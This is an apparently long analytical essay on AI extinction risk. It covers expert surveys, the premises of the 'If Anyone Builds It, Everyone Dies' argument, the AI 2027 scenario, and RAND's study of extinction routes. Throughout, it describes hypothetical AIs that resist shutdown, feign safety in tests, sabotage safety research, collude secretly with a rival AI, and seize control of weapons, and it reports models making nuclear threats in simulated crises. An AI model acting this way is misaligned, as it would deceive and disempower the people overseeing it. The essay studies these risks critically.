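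None of this shows what the 85% who didn't respond think. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored the invitation, suspects that junior people were more likely to reply because they get less email. If so, it may not matter much, since Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the estimates. Mitchell also notes that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences, where researchers might well have ranked present harms higher. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey for their reasons. Only 12 answered. Two of them gave reasons like Dietterich's, such as not wanting long-term risks to draw attention away from other problems, but 12 people are too few to show how common such reasons are.

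The same problem affects the UCL survey more, because it had a lower response rate and reports no comparable checks. AI Impacts makes this criticism, and it seems correct. However, UCL's sample was broader, including people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it, so part of the difference between the two groups may be real.

An experiment separate from both surveys tested the effect of wording. Researchers gave college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to state the risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than answers to the ordinary question. AI Impacts argues that someone whose real guess was one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that AI researchers are used to numbers. That is a good reply to the idea that people enter 5% by mistake,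 but it doesn't address the possibility that they have no settled belief and the wording creates one.

### Do the skeptics know the arguments?

Researchers might also disagree because some have never studied the case for concern. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this on 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he emailed. He asked how well they knew several ideas, including instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue the same subgoals. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract turns this into 21% who "had heard of" it, which understates how many had.)

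Field found that the least worried experts tended to know the least about AI safety ideas, and suggested that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Among people who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was weak (−0.23), so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Around one in ten respondents worked on AI safety, most of them from the fellowship where Field did the research, and this group alone would produce some correlation.

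Field's own experiment counts against his explanation. Each participant read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about dangerous technology and one an ordinary news story, and then rated the same statements again. Their views barely changed. If ignorance were the main cause of skepticism, a good summary of the argument should have changed at least some people's minds. But only 87 people remained after the reading, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

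His sample also shows that "worried" and "not worried" describe people poorly. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a risk can deserve concern and still be overstated.

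### How the answer changes with the people asked

Several kinds of expert made forecasts about AI in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, including superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events. The figures are dated, but they show how widely informed people can disagree. Grace and colleagues give the median for each group, and the table below adds three later groups.

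| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | Extinction by 2100 | 2% |
| Experts on AI | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | Extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI Impacts respondents (2023) | Extinction or disempowerment at any time | 5% |
| AI safety leaders (2026) | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
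| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or disempowerment at any time | 40–60% |

The AI experts in the tournament put the risk about eight times higher than the superforecasters did. Either estimate could be more accurate, since the AI experts knew the technology and the superforecasters knew how often dramatic predictions fail. However, the superforecasters' track record comes from questions that resolve within a few years.

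AI experts have also misjudged how fast AI would improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a benchmark of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one set of the problems. A researcher who expected decades to prepare might answer questions about extinction differently on learning that there were only a few years, though faster progress doesn't by itself make extinction more likely.

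The 25% comes from a survey of people invited to a summit on existential risk. In February 2026, 59 of them agreed to share their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95% with a mean of 34%. The lowest answer matched the median among AI researchers in 2023, even though the summit survey asked about the risk by a deadline.

This doesn't mean that the experts have become five times more worried, because people who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it and are unlikely to be invited to a summit on the subject. Some people in the field complained that the guest list favored one school of thought even within AI safety. The result does show what these specialists believe and that they disagree widely. Several of them also treated the question's two outcomes separately. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

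People interested in AI risk can give high estimates of it without having any expertise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event began, with the median in the 40–60% range. The question differed slightly from AI Impacts' version and was asked after two more years of AI progress, but people who attend an evening event about existential risk are not a random sample of any wider population.

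### The missing survey of 2026

No representative survey from 2026 appears to have asked AI researchers how likely extinction is. AI Impacts surveyed them again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still said the results were forthcoming. In November 2026, Kauk used researchers' answers from 2023 as his human benchmark.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. Researchers may well have changed their minds during a year of alarming incidents. But the two surveys asked different questions, and a researcher could want a slowdown to protect jobs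 or elections without expecting human extinction.

A new survey could settle much of the argument by putting both questions to the same random sample of researchers and asking about extinction and disempowerment separately. Asking AI models instead doesn't help. Kauk put the first AI Impacts question to 241 LLMs, which gave a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers vary far less than researchers' answers do, but Kauk thinks it unlikely that they are independent. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of the LLMs' explanations, so some of the answers may just repeat what people told AI Impacts in 2023.

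## The argument that AI could end humanity

An estimated 5% or 10% chance of extinction is only as credible as the reasoning behind it. The best-known version of that reasoning is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. They mean the title literally. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) explains that they fear a superintelligence built with anything like current methods, not any AI that exists today.

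Their argument has five premises:

1. AI comes to exceed humans by a wide margin at science, strategy and almost every other mental task.
2. Training does not reliably give such an AI the goals its developers intended.
3. Most goals give it reasons to stay in operation and to gain resources.
4. It becomes able to prevail over human opposition.
5. Humans die, either because the AI removes them as a threat or as a side effect of what it does with the Earth.

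The first premise is the "if" in the book's title, and the other four are the argument that deaths would follow. None of the five includes a date. Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard AI textbook, says in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that the case "isn't about imminence", so pushing a forecast back five years doesn't refute it.

Yoshua Bengio accepts much of this but claims less. His *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* argues that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence behave as its developers intend, and that anyone who says there is nothing to worry about should have to provide strong evidence. This argument only requires each premise to be plausible. In MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively, an estimate that requires each premise to be nearly certain.

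### Smarter machines with the wrong goals

MIRI sees no reason for AI to stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, an AI that plays the board game Go, started from scratch and surpassed every human player in three days, without studying any human games. The width of the birth canal has limited the size of the human brain, but a company that wants a bigger AI can often connect more chips. Bengio adds that an AI wouldn't need every human skill. If it matched the best AI researchers, a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once, and they could build a better AI.

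Go is a convenient example, though, because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, so an AI can learn by playing itself millions of times. Nobody can practice overthrowing a government that way, so being superhuman at games, or even at mathematics, doesn't guarantee being superhuman at politics or war. Bengio answers a related objection, that today's AI merely predicts the next word, by saying that only its abilities matter and that they have been growing for decades. That growth is a good reason to expect further progress, but it doesn't show that every ability will grow equally fast.

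The second premise depends on how companies make AI. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, a little at a time to make good outputs more likely. Engineers therefore grow an AI more than they design it, and nobody can tell what its goals are from the weights. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes the book's main analogy, which compares training to evolution. Evolution favored people who found energy-rich food, so people developed a taste for sugar. They then invented sucralose, which satisfies that taste but provides no energy. Similarly, an AI rewarded for pleasing people might pursue signs of pleasure, and might find that drugging people produces more of those signs.

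MIRI divides the alignment problem into two parts. Outer alignment is choosing a goal that would still be safe if a very capable AI pursued it to the limit. Inner alignment is getting the AI to adopt a chosen goal. MIRI considers inner alignment more fundamental because companies can't yet reliably give an AI any particular goal, whether safe or not.

Bengio compares the first problem to writing a contract. Suppose a company gives an AI a goal along with safety rules in ordinary language. If the goal is easy to reach within the rules, there is no problem. If it isn't, a capable AI will search for a reading of the rules that permits what it needs to do, much as corporate lawyers do, and a more capable one will find more loopholes. He also points out that, more simply, someone could give an AI a dangerous goal on purpose. Better alignment methods wouldn't prevent that and might make it easier.

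Kraus objects to the evolution analogy because AI companies, unlike evolution, have engineers who can pause the process, run tests and make changes. The companies also want to sell products that do what customers ask. Engineers could also use each generation of AI to help align the next.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to test safely is in a different situation from one that could kill everyone, so passing the tests proves little. MIRI compares this to testing whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. But Kraus notes that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why there should be a clean break between the two kinds of AI. If abilities grow gradually, each generation should reveal a good deal about the next.

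The premise that training "does not reliably give" the intended result is modest, and Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence supports it. But Yudkowsky and Soares need the much stronger claim that training will almost certainly fail, and analogies with evolution can't establish that.

### Why it would resist being switched off

The third premise is instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals need many of the same things. An AI designing a bridge and one trying to cure malaria both need computers, electricity and time, and both will fail if someone switches them off halfway.

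Suppose that an AI has a probability *p* of reaching its goal if it keeps running and *q* if people switch it off. Suppose also that resisting would lower its chance of success by *c*, because people might catch it and delete it. An AI that cares only about its goal will resist whenever

p − q > c.

For almost any long task, *p* is greater than *q*, but *c* changes as AI becomes more capable. A weak AI that people would easily catch does best by cooperating, while a stronger AI with the same goal might do best by resisting. This is why MIRI doesn't find obedience in today's models very reassuring.

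Many people suspect that those who make this argument are attributing human drives to software. *Machine without a ghost* (Dean, 2026) describes how automatically we assume that anyone who writes "I want to be free" has desires like ours, even when the writer is a machine. Animals evolved to fear death because those that didn't left fewer descendants, but chatbots did not develop through that process.

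Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the example of Stockfish, a chess program that defends its queen, sets traps and changes its plans when an opponent interferes, all without feelings. They say it "wants" to win only in the sense that it reliably acts in ways that lead to winning, and the inequality above likewise has no term for fear.

That answers the charge of anthropomorphism, but Stockfish doesn't fit the rest of the premise well. Anyone can close the laptop in the middle of a game and Stockfish won't resist, because it only computes chess moves. To resist shutdown, an AI must have goals about the outside world and understand that it is part of that world. MIRI responds that companies are building such AI, because an AI that can handle a months-long project has to anticipate obstacles and get around them. This seems right about the direction of the industry, but a company could also train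 an AI to value stopping when asked, so that being switched off would no longer count as failure. Whether that would work depends on premise 2.

Not everyone who makes this argument expects AI to have a simple survival instinct. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that individual copies of an AI wouldn't mind being shut down, since it happens to them constantly, but that the group would try to preserve itself, as companies do.

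### Whether it would win

MIRI asks readers to imagine a superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, getting through almost 200 years of thinking each week. The institute concedes that experiments would slow them down, since these wouldn't speed up as much as thinking. But it expects them to plan carefully and run many simulations, as designers of space probes do. They could also prepare many attacks at once and would need only one to work.

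But intelligence alone does not give an AI power. Kraus observes that Sable, the AI in the book's fictional story, gets past a series of obstacles, each of which people could strengthen. AI companies could make it harder to steal a model's weights, and laboratories could tighten their own security. Cheaper AI models could read everything a suspect model writes.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people would hand over much of the power themselves. AI Frontiers retells one of their examples, a language model called Truth Terminal that asked its followers on X for money to hire a server. It came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. The example shows that software can acquire money without robots or weapons, although Truth Terminal's followers were giving the money away and had no reason to stop it.

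Another objection is that the humans defending themselves would have powerful AI too. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) accepts the assumption that technology will advance enormously within a few years, and asks what happens if both sides have it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to align the defending systems either, so those systems might side with the rogue AI. That reply only works if premise 2 is true of nearly every powerful AI. If companies could align most of them well enough, one rogue system might be badly outnumbered.

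Bengio doubts that numbers would decide the outcome, because some weapons favor whoever strikes first. Unlike a human, an AI that releases a virus doesn't risk catching it.

This argument also risks being true only by definition. If superintelligence means AI that is better at strategy than all of humanity, it would presumably outmaneuver humanity. But the difficult question is then whether premise 1 is true, and evidence that AI is superhuman at programming doesn't show that it is.

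### Why people would die

An AI could permanently take control and still leave people alive, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it would not spare them, for two reasons. People might build a second superintelligence to compete with the first, so the first would have reason to get rid of them as a precaution. And even if the AI did not see people as a threat, it would have other uses for the land, sunlight and water they depend on. MIRI suggests that factories that build more factories could produce enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

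In this argument, AI would not need to hate people to end humanity. The book compares people with orangutans, which humans mostly like but whose forests they clear anyway. Soares says in Albergotti (2025), *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that flourishing people are "not the most efficient solution to almost any problem".

Economists might object that, under the principle of comparative advantage, even a superior party gains from trade with a weaker one. For example, a surgeon benefits from employing a secretary even if she types faster than he does. MIRI replies that the principle fails when the stronger party gains more by taking the weaker one's resources. After people invented cars, they turned many surplus horses into glue instead of continuing to trade with them.

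But plenty of horses are still alive, because some people enjoy having them around. *But why would the AI kill us?* concedes that an AI that cared about humans in this way wouldn't kill them, but says nobody knows how to create one. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little.

This is probably the weakest step. A superintelligence with the resources of a solar system would give up very little by sparing one planet, so even a faint preference for keeping humans might be enough. Training on vast amounts of human writing makes such a preference more likely than it would be in a randomly chosen mind. The preference could take an unpleasant form, as in *AI 2027*, where Consensus-1 saves scans of its victims' brains for study or possible revival. Someone who accepts the first four premises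 should expect humanity to lose control, but could reasonably doubt that everyone would die.

### The premises as a story

The "race" ending of *AI 2027* follows the argument closely. Its main characters are a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a series of AI models named Agent-1 to Agent-5.

| When | What happens | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| March to September 2027 | OpenBrain uses AI to do AI research, until each copy of Agent-4 is better at it than any human. | 1 |
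| September 2027 | Training mostly rewards Agent-4 for success at hard tasks, and often can't distinguish honest answers from ones that look honest. Agent-4 comes to treat honesty as an annoying constraint. | 2 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 sabotages safety research that might expose it and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. | 3 |
| September to October 2027 | Researchers find signs of this and circulate a memo, which a whistleblower leaks in October. A committee then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. | None |
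| November 2027 to 2029 | Agent-5 wins the trust of officials and gains control of factories and weapons. It makes a secret deal with its Chinese rival, and Consensus-1 replaces them both. | 4 |
| 2030 | Consensus-1 finds that people are in the way of its expansion and kills them. | 5 |

The vote doesn't follow from any of the premises. If two of the six had voted the other way, the committee would have stopped using Agent-4, and the scenario has a second ending in which OpenBrain shuts it down. Premise 4 therefore depends on the unstated condition that people don't stop the AI while they still can.

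Other turns in the story depend on technical guesses. For example, OpenBrain's models come to reason in long lists of numbers that people can't read. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that AI might still be reasoning mostly in English when it automates AI research. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, they say, and their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

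A scenario like this can show that the premises fit together, because readers can check that no step contradicts an earlier one or requires anyone to act absurdly. It can also reveal hidden conditions, such as the vote. It can't show how likely the outcome is, because the writers choose each event. For instance, they had the American and Chinese AIs cooperate against humanity rather than expose each other.

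The AI Futures Project has also written other versions. In early 2026 it published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which OpenBrain has two strong rivals only a month behind, because the real race looked closer than the one the group had imagined.

### Whether warning signs would help

In *AI 2027*, people notice the danger. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause, but the leading Chinese company is only two months behind, and the committee is unwilling to lose the lead.

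The story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is less convincing on this point. Its AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Yet, as Kraus complains, its developers do no real safety testing, no meaningful regulation exists, and nobody suspects an AI when a plague breaks out. In reality, people have responded to the warnings. By mid-September 2026, the head of Anthropic and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had called for ways to slow development.

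Yudkowsky and Soares answered the objection in August 2025 in *Will there be warning shots?*, another part of the supplement. They argue that a disaster clear enough to alarm everyone would probably come from a fairly stupid AI, and companies could then say the solution was a smarter AI. They add that danger might not grow in proportion to ability, and that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet.

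Their best point is that a warning is much less useful to people who don't know what went wrong. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line and redesigned the spacecraft. When an AI misbehaves, its developers can retrain it until the behavior becomes rare, but they can't trace the behavior to a comparable fault.

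They also wrote that humanity had met the existing warning signs with "a collective shrug". That was no longer true by the autumn of 2026, but the alarm hadn't stopped companies from releasing more capable models. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* concludes that there may never be a warning that produces an adequate response, partly because such a warning would have to come early enough for people to act on it.

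### Whether anyone could test the claim

Albergotti complains that there is "really no way to disprove" the book's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish hard calls, such as predicting which moves Stockfish will use to beat an amateur, from easy calls, such as predicting that it will win. Stockfish has a long record of beating people, though, and there is no such record for a superintelligence.

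People can still test the premises separately. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) argues that researchers can investigate mechanisms and test components even without a historical rate of extinction. But the paper also argues that a credible forecast should specify which observations would change it.

MIRI's position makes this difficult. It treats misbehavior in tests as a sign of danger but says good behavior might be an act. Both can be true, but only up to a point. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has dangerous goals. Suppose also that 30% of dangerous models would fail a certain test, along with 5% of safe ones. A failure raises the probability of danger to

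0.15 / (0.15 + 0.025) ≈ 86%,

and a pass lowers it to

0.35 / (0.35 + 0.475) ≈ 42%.

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence than failing one, but it is still evidence. If dangerous models were so good at pretending to be safe that a pass meant nothing, they would hardly ever fail, and failures wouldn't be a sign of danger either. MIRI could reasonably reply that today's models are bad at pretending and that tests will become less informative as models get better at it. In that case, results from today's models, including the reassuring ones, deserve the most weight.

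### Multiplying the premises

The conclusion needs all five premises, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each has a 60% chance of being true, and the chances are independent, the probability of all five is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 8%.

At 80% each, the result is about 33%.

| Chance of each premise | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1% |
| 55% | 5% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 33% |
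| 98% | 90% |

Small disagreements about the premises therefore become large disagreements about extinction. Nobody could say with confidence whether a premise deserves 55% or 60%, yet using 60% instead of 55% for every premise raises the result by more than half. MIRI's figure of 90% requires about 98% for every premise. Someone who gives each premise only a 40% chance of being true still arrives at 1%. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Bengio called even a 1% chance of a catastrophe such as extinction "not acceptable". He also rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake makes even the tiniest probability decisive, because his argument requires neither infinite losses nor tiny probabilities.

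But the five premises depend on each other. The correct calculation uses the probability of each premise given that the earlier ones are true, which can be very different from the probability people give when they consider that premise alone. For example, an AI that is far more capable than humans is more likely to defeat them. And if aligning one AI is very hard, aligning the AI systems that guard it is probably hard too.

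Suppose that there are two possibilities, each with a 50% chance. Either AI is hard to control, and each premise has a 90% chance of being true, or it is easy to control, and each has a 30% chance. The average for each premise is 60%, as before. But the probability of all five is now

½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.3⁵ ≈ 30%,

almost four times the 8% from simple multiplication. This is why Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, recommends averaging the product over a range of possible values, which could come from a poll of experts, when nobody knows the true ones.

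The truth of one premise can also make another less likely. An AI with the wrong goals may reveal them by misbehaving, and people who catch it will guard it more carefully. If that lowers the chance of premise 4 from 60% to 30%, the 8% falls to about 4%.

The estimate also depends on how many steps the argument is split into. People rarely say they are 98% sure of anything about the future, so a critic can lower the estimate by adding steps, without finding a new weakness. Five steps at 80% each give 33%, while ten give 11%. A supporter can raise the estimate by combining several doubtful claims into one plausible sentence, as in Premise 4, which leaves out the committee's vote.

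Even a perfect calculation would give only the probability that this argument is right. If one premise is false, people could still die in another way, for instance if someone used an obedient AI to design a virus.

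## Whether AI could physically kill everyone

The last two premises assume that a superintelligence would have the physical means to kill about 8 billion people. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, a RAND team tried to work out whether any AI could. The team's leader, Michael Vermeer, who later summarized the paper in Scientific American, is a physical scientist who regarded pandemics and nuclear war as more real dangers than AI doom.

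Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would want to. They defined extinction as the death of every human, so a scenario in which AI killed 99% of people and destroyed civilization would not count.

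The hypothesis is sensible to test because one good counterexample would refute it. But the word "conclusively" makes it easier to defend than it looks, because a plausible scenario isn't enough to refute it. And if three people fail to find a conclusive scenario, they haven't shown that none exists.

### Three ways to kill everyone

The team found nuclear war the easiest to rule out. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, they couldn't irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The ash comparison is loose, since nobody knows how much ash it would take to kill every human. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusion that the team "could find no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

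The team found engineered pathogens harder to dismiss. It thought a combination of them could probably be almost 100% lethal, and that AI could help spread them quickly. The main obstacle was that some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they heard of the outbreak. An AI would have to reach those people too, possibly after the workers who ran its power stations had died. The team couldn't tell whether this scenario was likely, but couldn't rule it out.

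The hypothesis came closest to failing on the climate. The team thought ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone because people could move toward the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of these gases would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" but adds that it is unclear how AI would help. Somebody would have to run chemical plants on a huge scale and hide their purpose, and a human government could attempt that without AI.

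Vermeer argues that none of this could happen by accident. To succeed, an AI would need all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as factories or weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without humans to maintain it

He thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The study therefore supports the claim that extinction would be very hard to cause, but not the claim that AI could never cause it.

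### The last 0.01%

According to Vermeer, a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000. The 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters and experts estimated extinction risks, counted any fall below 5,000 people as extinction. To get there from 8.2 billion, a disaster would have to kill

1 − 5,000/8,200,000,000 ≈ 99.99994%

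of the population. Going from 99.99% to that figure barely changes the death toll, but it is the hardest part. The remaining people are the ones the disaster has already missed, on remote islands, at polar research stations or at sea. A pathogen's lethality also applies only to people who catch it. If one person in 1,000 stayed isolated, about 8 million would survive even a disease that killed everyone it infected.

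*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate how often a genetically engineered pandemic would lead to extinction. The superforecasters' answers imply 0.2% and the experts' 3.9%, or about one such pandemic in 26. These forecasts predate today's AI, and they cover pandemics in general rather than ones designed to kill everyone.

Counting survivors can also make people too confident. If 99.99% of people died, a city of a million would have 100 inhabitants left, some of them small children. The RAND team recognized that such a population would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster. They also recognized that an attacker could combine several methods, so that no single one had to kill everyone.

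An argument for extinction therefore needs more steps than an argument for catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that such an argument must explain why people would fail to intervene, survive and adapt, and that evidence for one step doesn't by itself support the others. The paper treats extinction separately from a collapse that some people survive but civilization never recovers from.

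*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses a lower threshold than RAND's study, collecting scenarios in which AI leads to the deaths of "all or almost all humans". The 99.99% lethal pathogen would presumably qualify, although it would count as a failure in RAND's study.

### Why many researchers worry more about smaller disasters

For nearly everyone alive, it would make no difference whether 99.99% or 100% of people died. A disaster that leaves survivors is also easier to cause, so it is probably more likely.

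The mathematician Timothy Gowers is unsure how much to worry about extinction. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he notes that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. A 0.4% reduction in the probability of a war that would kill 2 billion people would save about as many. If such a war is much more likely than extinction, there may well be more risk to remove. This comparison counts only people who are alive now, and anyone who also counts the generations who would never be born will give extinction far more weight.

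Nuclear war is the main example, and the RAND team considered three ways AI could help start one. A government could deliberately include AI in its decisions about nuclear weapons, AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or AI could gain unauthorized control of nuclear systems. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports the team's view that strict safeguards prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons "at present", but that this could change if governments build AI into the chain of decisions.

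An AI could be dangerous without controlling any missiles. If it wrongly reported an incoming attack to a president, the president might order a launch. *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* outlines six ways AI could make nuclear escalation more likely, including through AI that militaries use inside nuclear command systems, around nuclear weapons, or against them.

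*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested leading LLMs in simulated nuclear crises. All of them made nuclear threats. They used tactical nuclear weapons less often, and all-out nuclear war was rare. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of an accident built into the simulation rather than a deliberate choice. But the models never made even a symbolic concession when they were losing.

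A model that plays a head of state in a simulation may behave differently from one that advises a real head of state, so these results can't show how likely war is. The models' refusal to concede is still a reason to keep such models away from real crises, because backing down is one of the main ways leaders avoid war.

ABC News reports that many AI researchers are more afraid of people using AI to wipe out their enemies than of AI agents deciding to end humanity. Company leaders seem to have a similar concern. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), almost all the leaders its reporters ask in private say their greatest fear is that someone might use AI to make a pathogen before governments and companies have good enough ways to detect and stop it. Axios calls this plausible but not likely. Such a pathogen could kill an enormous number of people and, by RAND's reasoning, still fall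 well short of causing extinction.

### A design is not a weapon

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, several biologists and engineers objected that the most extreme scenarios leave out most of the work they would require. 凤凰网's *多名研究人员称“AI末日论”存在夸大成分* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider story, quotes Anselm Levskaya, a Google engineer who has built DNA synthesizers and worked on engineering viruses. Levskaya says that someone still has to make an AI-designed virus in a laboratory and test it extensively, and that whether it is dangerous depends on complex biology that nobody can simply design at a desk. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who heads a university in Abu Dhabi, says that people who equate a blueprint with a virus are either lying to get attention or ignorant.

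The virologist Angela Rasmussen is similarly scornful. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (2026), she calls the scenarios popular in biosecurity "speculative historical fiction about pathogens" and says people usually bring them up when they have no evidence. She adds that real virologists work under several layers of regulation.

This objection is strong against anyone who treats a design as a finished weapon. Coxon himself wrote that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". But the objection mostly describes work that human specialists can do. It shows that an AI would need help from people or machines, and the replies are about how it might get that help.

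The simplest reply is that an AI could pay people or trick them. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, suggests in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI could steal from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people for whatever it needed. Those people wouldn't have to know who they were working for or what the project was.

But hiring people doesn't guarantee success. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists and still failed to make an effective biological weapon. An AI might give better advice than the cult's scientists did, but each extra worker might become suspicious and call the police.

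A second reply is that machines are becoming able to do the physical work. Four months after the extinction study, Vermeer himself, with Bonds and other colleagues, warned in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025) that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI or the people using one. The worst outcomes they describe are mass-casualty attacks and war, not extinction. They think existing security practices could reduce the danger if companies applied them properly, and they recommend building robots for specialized jobs rather than robots that can do everything.

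Automated laboratories are a more direct answer to Levskaya, because their machines can run tests that would otherwise need a technician. They would save labor and reduce the number of people who might notice something wrong. They wouldn't remove the wait for biological results, because automation doesn't make cells grow faster.

Governments could also prepare. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about a robot insurgency. The participants' priorities were the ability to analyze AI and cyber threats quickly, more resilient critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan prepared before the crisis began.

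### Would the AI die first?

Some skeptics argue that AI couldn't kill everyone because it depends on people. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, describes one version of this argument, in which superintelligence will probably arrive before machines can maintain themselves. On this view, if civilization collapsed, the AI would stop working and some humans would outlive it.

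Data centers need electricity, spare parts and new chips, and the supply chains behind them involve millions of workers. This dependence on people is a good argument against a sudden AI attack in the near future. But an AI that understood its dependence could wait until robots had taken over enough of that work, so the argument may only show that extinction would come later.

It also assumes that the killing would have to continue after the AI stopped. That isn't true of every scenario. The gases in RAND's climate case would go on heating the planet for centuries after the last computer had failed. In fact, each of RAND's four requirements seems to have a possible exception:

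| What RAND says an AI would need | When it might manage without it |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | People die as a side effect, for example from the heat of the AI's factories |
| Control of physical systems | People operate the systems for it |
| Persuasion and concealment | It is already in control and nobody can stop it |
| Survival without human maintainers | The damage continues by itself |

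The exceptions don't make extinction easy. An AI that controlled no machines would need to be very persuasive, and one that didn't hide would need to be very powerful. But the exceptions do suggest that people shouldn't feel safe just because one of the four requirements is missing.

The Observatory's strongest argument, which concerns the exception in the third row, is that conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI that had gained permanent control could kill the rest by any method, however slowly.

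The 0.01% is misleading, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and an AI would need something equivalent. But the wider point holds, because RAND's calculations assume that people are free to isolate themselves and fight back, and they might not be after a permanent loss of control. Extinction would then depend mainly on the AI's goals. One commenter objected that this changed the question, since RAND had asked about ways to kill everyone, and asked for a concrete strategy that would work. The Observatory correctly replied that control makes killing easier, but that doesn't explain how the AI would gain control.

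### Routes that nobody has listed

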